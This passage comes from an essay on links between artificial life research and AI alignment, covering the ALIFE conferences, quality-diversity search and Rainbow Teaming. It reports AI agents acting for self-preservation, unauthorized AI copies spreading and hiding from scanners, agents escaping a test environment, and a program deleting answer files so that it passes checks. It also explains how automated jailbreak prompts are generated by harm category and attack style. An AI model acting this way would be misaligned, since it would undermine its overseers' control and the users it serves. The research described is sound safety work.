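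The treasure experiment is even harder to interpret. Agents that refused to cross the poison may have been trying to survive, or they may have predicted that they would die before reaching the treasure. GPT-4.1 complied every time but advanced only 6.7 squares on average on the poisoned route, against 14 on the safe one, which suggests that the poison killed it on the way. If so, the task was probably impossible, so the other agents lost nothing by refusing.

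A better test would separately vary whether survival helps with the task and whether the prompt describes the situation as a fight for life. Suppose an agent is sorting files and learns that its process will end when a counter reaches zero. If it tries to stop the counter only when there are files left to sort, it is probably treating survival as a means to finish the task. If it tries only when the prompt calls the counter its remaining life, it is probably imitating people.

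Masumori and Ikegami themselves attribute the behavior mostly to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. If they are right, AI systems can act to preserve themselves without any history of blind selection, and Boudry's claim is too strong, at least about behavior. He could reply that the models only appear to want to live. That may be true, but an agent that kills its neighbor does the same harm either way.

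The remedy depends on the cause. Developers might use different training to remove self-preservation that a system learned by imitation, whereas selection would keep bringing it back. Imitation and selection could also work together, because selection needs some copies that already resist deletion, and imitation could supply them.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that society could make use of survival pressure by giving resources and support to AI systems that share its values, so that cooperation helps them survive. This would work only while people controlled the resources. If AI systems could get what they needed elsewhere, the same pressure would favor those that no longer needed people's approval.

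### Signs of an ecosystem

AI systems have copied themselves in experiments, but that does not yet amount to a lineage. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated test environment. This shows that confinement can fail, but not that the agents had begun to evolve. Another commenter on Boudry's work nevertheless cites the break-in as proof that the line between domesticated and feral AI has collapsed.

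A move from breeding to an ecosystem would leave three kinds of evidence:

- copies that no person launched or approved, running on resources they obtained themselves;
- differences between copies that persist in their descendants;
- a trait that spreads because it helps copies multiply, although no person selected for it.

The last would be the most convincing evidence and the hardest to obtain. A trait can become common by luck, for example if an early copy happens to land on a fast computer. Pilgrim and colleagues accounted for luck by comparing their markets with random replacement. Investigators outside a laboratory could compare separate outbreaks instead.

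Suppose unauthorized copies of a system are spreading on ten unconnected networks, and the share of copies that hide from scanners is rising on all ten. If hiding made no difference and each share was equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten rising would be 1 in 1,024. Investigators would still have to check that nobody was releasing new copies that were better at hiding, because that would be breeding by an attacker. If they found nobody doing this, the copies would be evolving on their own.

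## What contact between the two fields has produced

Few people have worked in both alife and alignment. The most deliberate attempt to bring the two groups together was at ALIFE, the main annual artificial life conference, in Sapporo, Japan, in July 2023. The attempt produced six papers and a workshop, but there is little sign of lasting collaboration. The most useful exchange happened outside the conference, when machine learning researchers used a search method from alife to find failures in language models.

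### The 2023 session and workshop

Simon McGregor and Chris Buckley of the University of Sussex and Rory Greig, a research engineer at DeepMind, organized a special session and a workshop at the conference. McGregor later co-wrote the proof that an observer can find a goal in any deterministic system.

The session was called "(In)human Values and Artificial Agency". According to ALIFE 2023's *Special Sessions* (2023), the organizers would consider technical papers, philosophy, opinion pieces and literature reviews, as long as each had some link to both alife and AI safety. They especially wanted work on the values that artificial agents show in their behavior and how those relate to human values. Their suggested topics included embodiment and collective behavior from alife, and wrongly learned goals and selection theorems from alignment. They offered $500 for the best presentation.

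The organizers also looked for contributors outside alife. Greig posted a *Call for submissions* on a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He also commented there or on a related site, as rorygreig, that people who attend ALIFE "may have a lot to contribute to AI safety".

The workshop, "Values in the machine", was meant to introduce alife researchers to alignment, according to ALIFE 2023's *Workshops* (2023). *ALIFE 2023* (2023), an event page from the local group AI Safety 東京, lists two invited speakers. John Wentworth had proposed looking for selection theorems, and Daniel Polani is a computer scientist who studies how much control agents have over what they will sense. Wentworth also joined a panel with Takashi Ikegami, Jan Kulveit, Katsunori Miyahara and Mel Andrews.

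Ikegami later co-wrote the study of language models competing for food, and Kulveit co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Both papers are about problems that interest the two fields, but nothing shows that the workshop prompted either.

ALIFE 2023's *Programme* (2023) lists two 80-minute slots for the workshop on the last day. The first clashed with a session on alife and society, which probably appealed to many of the same people.

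### What the session's papers argued

ALIFE 2023 accepted 142 of 243 submissions, according to its *Preface* (2023). Six of those accepted, about 4 percent, belonged to the special session, four as talks and two as posters.

In his own talk, McGregor asked whether ChatGPT is really disembodied. He distinguished between having a body that people can touch and interacting physically with the rest of the world. ChatGPT has no tangible body, but he argued that its text channels could serve as its senses and its means of acting. He found no good theoretical reason why embodied thought should require a tangible body.

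This conflicts with the common view in artificial life research that language needs a body to give it meaning. It conflicts less with the enactive account of agency, which requires a system to keep itself in existence, because ChatGPT could interact with the world without having to do that. Models that can only write messages still matter for safety because text can have physical effects, for example when a model persuades an engineer to open the wrong valve.

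Seth Bullock and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to human oversight. Volunteers watched a simulated swarm of search-and-rescue robots and had to decide whether it was working badly and, if so, whether the cause was faulty or malicious robots. They found this difficult, and those who interacted more with the swarm were not significantly more accurate. The simulation was idealized, but the result suggests that a person closely involved with a group of machines may not notice when some of them work against the group.

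The other two talks were philosophical. Abootaleb Safdari argued that people can come to trust robots through a long history of interaction, without weighing evidence that the robots are reliable. If so, a person could trust an unsafe AI system because it had become familiar. Cristiano Calì argued that the most ambitious kind of free will, if it exists, can never be reproduced in a machine. This has little bearing on alignment, because a program can do things its designers didn't intend without having free will, as GenProg did when it deleted the answer files.

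Charles Wan presented a poster about agents with several objectives, and Nora Ammann and Clem von Stengel presented one about planning in different kinds of intelligent system. The ALIFE 2023 programme also lists Flow-Lenia in the session, although the proceedings file it under playfulness and its abstract does not mention safety. Lenia is a family of simulated worlds in which smooth, blob-like patterns move and keep their shape. Flow-Lenia lets each pattern carry its own local rules, so several species can share a world.

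Some of the conference's most relevant work was outside the session. Kucharavy and his colleagues presented their comparison of evolution and neural network training as an ordinary poster, and Biehl and Virgo did the same with their work on interpreting machines as reasoners. Another session included a study of how to regulate future AI systems through markets. Counting only the six papers therefore underestimates how much alife research bears on alignment, though it gives a better estimate of how many people were writing for both audiences.

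### Efforts to recruit researchers

Wentworth spoke for about 20 minutes, mainly to recruit alife researchers to work on questions about agency that matter for alignment. He wanted to "nerd-snipe" them, which is slang for distracting people with a problem too interesting to ignore, so he presented these questions as openings for research.

Greig was pleasantly surprised by how positively the audience responded. That is encouraging, but it is an organizer's impression of a single half-day session, and people often enjoy a talk without changing what they work on. A better measure would be how many listeners later published on these questions, but there is no public count.

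A fellowship can do more than a talk, because it pays people to change direction. PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, studies parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. Its fellowship pairs researchers from fields such as biology and physics with AI safety mentors for about three months. Ammann, who founded PIBBSS, attended the conference, and her poster is the clearest link to PIBBSS in the proceedings. However, PIBBSS recruits from many fields, so its work is evidence that alignment can use ideas from other fields generally, not specifically from alife.

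Emily Dardaman, who spoke on the conference's closing panel, thought the alife community was neglecting safety. She studied AI and teamwork at a research institute run by the consulting firm BCG. Her *Controlling creations* (2023) describes researchers racing to evolve a new form of life and giving it agency and autonomy. "But we're not talking much about ensuring they don't break badly", she writes. She also quoted Farmer and Belin's 1991 warning from the proceedings of an earlier alife conference. This is one visitor's view of a single week, but it is consistent with the small number of papers in the session.

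### ALIFE after 2023

The organizers of ALIFE 2024, in Copenhagen, noted the pressure on academic research to become more applied and chose instead to celebrate the fundamental science of artificial life. One workshop, on "the evolution of things", was closely related to concerns about evolvable AI. Its long-term vision was of machine populations that develop themselves in the real world through evolution and learning. The workshop's agenda included possible dangers and ethical concerns, but its broader purpose was to build a community that would develop such machines.

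At the October 2025 conference in Kyoto, a workshop on how goals arise in natural and artificial systems was aimed partly at alignment researchers and had AI safety as one of its applications, according to CLEA, a research center in Brussels. Another session brought alife and AI researchers together, but ALIFE 2025's *Call for papers* (2025) invited work on how self-organization could enrich neural networks, which is mainly a question about making AI more capable.

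The 2026 ALIFE conference took place in August in Waterloo, Canada, alongside a conference on applied mathematics. Its theme was "Living and Lifelike Complex Adaptive Systems" (ALIFE 2026, 2026).

There is little sign that the 2023 session led to a regular series. The conference can sustain one, since its session on alife and society was in its seventh year in 2023 and its ninth in 2025 (*ALIFE & SOCIETY IX*). But special sessions depend on volunteers to propose them, so the lack of an obvious successor may mean only that the three organizers were too busy to run another.

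### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

In 2008, at an earlier ALIFE conference, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley presented novelty search, the method that did cross over. It rewards behavior that differs from what the search has already found and ignores progress toward the goal. They tested it on simulated robots in a maze. The usual score, based on how close a robot finished to the exit, led robots into dead ends that they could leave only by moving away from the exit.

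Novelty search looked only at where each robot stopped. A robot's novelty was its average distance from the k nearest stopping points of other robots, including a stored selection of earlier ones:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k.

If k is 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 7 units from its nearest neighbors has a novelty of 4, the average of those distances. A robot in a crowded dead end might have a novelty of only 0.5, even if it is right beside the exit. Once the dead ends filled up, robots could score well only by going somewhere else. In the harder maze, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, while search using the usual score found one in 3.

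This success depended on the maze's outer wall. When Lehman and Stanley later opened it, novelty search usually failed, because robots could keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside.

In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published MAP-Elites, a method that looks for variety and quality together. It is the best-known form of quality-diversity search, which collects many different good solutions instead of one best solution. It works like this:

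1. Researchers choose a few features of behavior or design and use them to divide a grid into cells.
2. The program creates some random solutions, scores them and puts each in the cell that matches its features.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random, copies the solution there and mutates the copy.
4. It tests the mutant to find its score and its features.
5. If the matching cell is empty, the mutant takes it. If the cell is occupied, the mutant replaces the current solution only if it has a better score.
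6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5, often many thousands of times.

An evolutionary algorithm can sort jumping creatures into a grid by height and number of legs, keeping the best jumper in each cell. If a short, two-legged creature that jumps 7 cm has a short, two-legged offspring that jumps 9 cm, the offspring replaces its parent. A tall, four-legged mutant that jumps only 2 cm stays if its cell is empty, and its descendants may eventually jump much higher than those of the short creature. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weak agents in its archive for the same reason.

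A grid can also help reveal a bad score. In a grid sorted by height, Krcah's motionless towers could have replaced only other tall creatures, so the short jumpers would have survived in their own cells. The score would have been just as flawed, but the towers would have been easier to notice beside creatures that really jumped.

Mouret, Clune and two colleagues soon showed that variety was useful in practice. They used MAP-Elites to generate thousands of ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged the robot, it tried a few promising alternatives and in less than two minutes found one that worked.

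### Rainbow Teaming

Companies look for failures in their language models by red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. An automated search that keeps only the most successful attack may produce many versions of the same trick. A developer who blocks that trick learns little about the model's other weaknesses.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) treated this as a quality-diversity problem. In its main experiments, the grid had ten kinds of harm, such as fraud and cybercrime, along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play and misspelling, along the other. Each cell held one prompt. The method follows MAP-Elites closely:

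| Part of the search | Jumping creatures | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | A creature | A prompt |
| Features of a cell | Height and number of legs | Kind of harm and style of attack |
| Mutation | A random change | A rewrite by a language model |
| Evaluation | Height of the jump | Another model judges the answers to two prompts |
| Replacement | The higher jump wins | The prompt with the more harmful answer wins |

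Suppose the search starts with a prompt about fraud that uses role play, and the target cell is for prompts about cybercrime that use misspellings. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise, the model under test answers the new prompt, and a judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt.

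Comparing answers avoids a problem with fixed scores. If a judge rated harm from 1 to 10, the search could not improve on a prompt that had already received a 10. But the judge can still make mistakes, and a search that keeps whatever the judge prefers will tend to find them, so the designers also checked the results with other evaluators.

Rainbow Teaming found hundreds of successful attacks, and more than 90 percent of the prompts in its final grids worked against the models it tested. Many also worked on models the search had not targeted. Samvelyan and colleagues then trained a model on the attacks paired with safe answers, which made the model far more resistant without a noticeable loss of general ability. When they ran the search again on the improved model, the search succeeded much less often but still found new attacks.

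Meta used the method to generate adversarial prompts for the safety training of its Llama 3 models. Other researchers have modified it. Ruby Teaming added a memory of earlier mutations, Ferret generated several mutations at a time and kept the most promising, and RainbowPlus allowed more than one prompt per cell.

This is the strongest example of alife contributing a working tool to AI safety. Developers used an algorithm from alife, whereas they took only a lesson from the widely shared stories about misbehaving creatures. Large language models made the algorithm much more useful to them because a model can rewrite a sentence sensibly, while a random change usually produces nonsense.

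Rainbow Teaming is less open-ended than its origins suggest. People choose the grid, so the search is thorough only within the kinds of harm and attack they have thought of. It could fill every cell and still miss a model that cheats when it recognizes a test, unless someone had included that kind of failure in the grid.

The meeting in Sapporo also contributed little to the transfer. Samvelyan and colleagues came from machine learning groups interested in open-endedness, where MAP-Elites was already well known. One of them, Jakob Foerster, had co-written a paper at ALIFE 2023, but it was about learning to learn and was in a session on evolution.

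### Foundation models in the search for artificial life

Ideas have also moved in the other direction. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) used large pretrained models to look for interesting simulated worlds. Before this, alife researchers often had to adjust a simulation's rules by hand and watch what happened. Stanley, who co-invented novelty search, co-wrote the paper.

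The method, called ASAL, relies on models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers. A picture and a caption that match have similar lists. ASAL runs simulations, takes pictures of them and uses the lists to search for a world that matches a description, a world that keeps producing new images, or a collection of worlds that look as different from one another as possible.

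To measure continuing novelty, ASAL compares each picture with the most similar earlier picture from the same run. If these similarities average 0.95 in one world and 0.70 in another, the second has produced more visual novelty. Using such measures, Kumar and colleagues found unfamiliar patterns in Lenia and in the flocking simulation boids. They also found simple grid worlds that kept changing, like Conway's Game of Life.

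The measure would give a high score to a television that switches between unrelated channels, even though this fails the learnability condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. CLIP also learned from pictures and captions that people put online, so it may overlook novelty that people would not normally photograph or describe. ASAL makes it much easier to search for lifelike worlds, but a person still has to judge whether a high score is meaningful.

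Kumar won the award for best paper talk at ALIFE 2025. Contact between alife and machine learning is easier to find than contact between alife and alignment. Contact with machine learning is not necessarily good for safety, because better automatic search could help people build open-ended systems before they know how to control them.

### Discovery and assurance

Alife researchers mostly want to discover what is possible, while alignment researchers also need to know whether a system is safe enough to use. In the ALIFE 2023 proceedings, the editors wrote that they wanted alife to lead to breakthroughs beyond current AI models, which they called "incredible but still, we believe, empty shells". A researcher who takes that view has a reason to build something more lifelike and less reason to spend years studying how today's models fail.

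The two fields have different aims, so they need different standards of evidence. One parasite in Tierra proves that parasites can evolve there, but a single run without parasites doesn't prove that they never will. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, a researcher can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.

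Rainbow Teaming's prompts help developers find and fix a model's weaknesses, but developers need a separate test to estimate how often users will encounter them. The search discards thousands of weaker prompts to find the 100 in the grid, so a model that fails on 90 of those 100 does not fail in 90 percent of ordinary conversations. A model might fail on all 100 and handle the next million ordinary requests safely.

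The gap need not be permanent, because quality-diversity search could also help with assurance. Researchers could use it to find many kinds of failure, then measure how often each occurs in a random sample of real use.

### Definitions, money and careers

The two fields also use some of the same words differently. Dardaman reported that intelligence, learning and consciousness were poorly defined at the conference and hard to measure even where people agreed on a definition. One AI researcher joked to her that it was futile to ask AI researchers to use concepts carefully.

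Agency causes the most disagreement, because enactive researchers set a much stricter standard for it than alignment researchers do. *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (2024) argues that most AI consists of tools without motivations of their own ("the robots could not care less"), so the blame for existential risk may lie entirely with their users. Much of this disagreement is about what "agency" means, not about what the systems might do.

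Cost is another obstacle. Ray could watch parasites evolve on a laptop in less than an hour, but Zhang and colleagues put the cost of one main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine at about $22,000. Following Taylor and Hallam's advice to run every experiment nine times would cost about $200,000 and take more than four months if the runs were done one after another. Small alife experiments are therefore good for developing methods that need many repetitions, but testing those methods on large models would still be expensive.

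Researchers in the two fields also publish in different places. Alife has its own journal and conference, while alignment researchers mostly use machine learning conferences and online forums. The organizers of the 2023 workshop wrote that safety researchers might not otherwise have considered submitting to ALIFE. Even online attendance required a fee, although the organizers offered some help with it. Rory Greig's announcement of the workshop received no comments on a forum that many safety researchers read.

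Researchers have little financial reason to move between the two fields. ALIFE 2023 had nine sponsors, mostly Japanese companies, foundations and research institutes, and none was primarily an AI safety funder. Conference sponsors are only a rough guide to who pays for research, and alignment groups have supported some alife theorists' work on agency, but through a few grants and short fellowships that are not enough to sustain a career.

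Ideas may pass between fields most reliably when researchers change fields themselves. Lehman, Stanley and Clune all worked at OpenAI for a time after leaving Uber, and Stanley led a team on open-endedness at OpenAI. They brought knowledge that would have been hard to pick up from a workshop. However, an AI company can use that knowledge to make its systems more capable as well as safer.

Greig's plans show how hard it is to work between the fields without dedicated funding. He thought Lenia might be a good testbed for theories of agency, because its creatures are more robust than those in simpler grid worlds and researchers can search for them with gradient descent. He wanted to develop a measure that could pick out the creatures automatically, then see whether searching for high values of it would produce anything people would recognize as an agent. But Greig had a full-time job, so this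 would have to be a side project. He also said that he was drawn to it largely because he found such worlds "fascinating and fun", and that he did not consider it the most promising direction for alignment.
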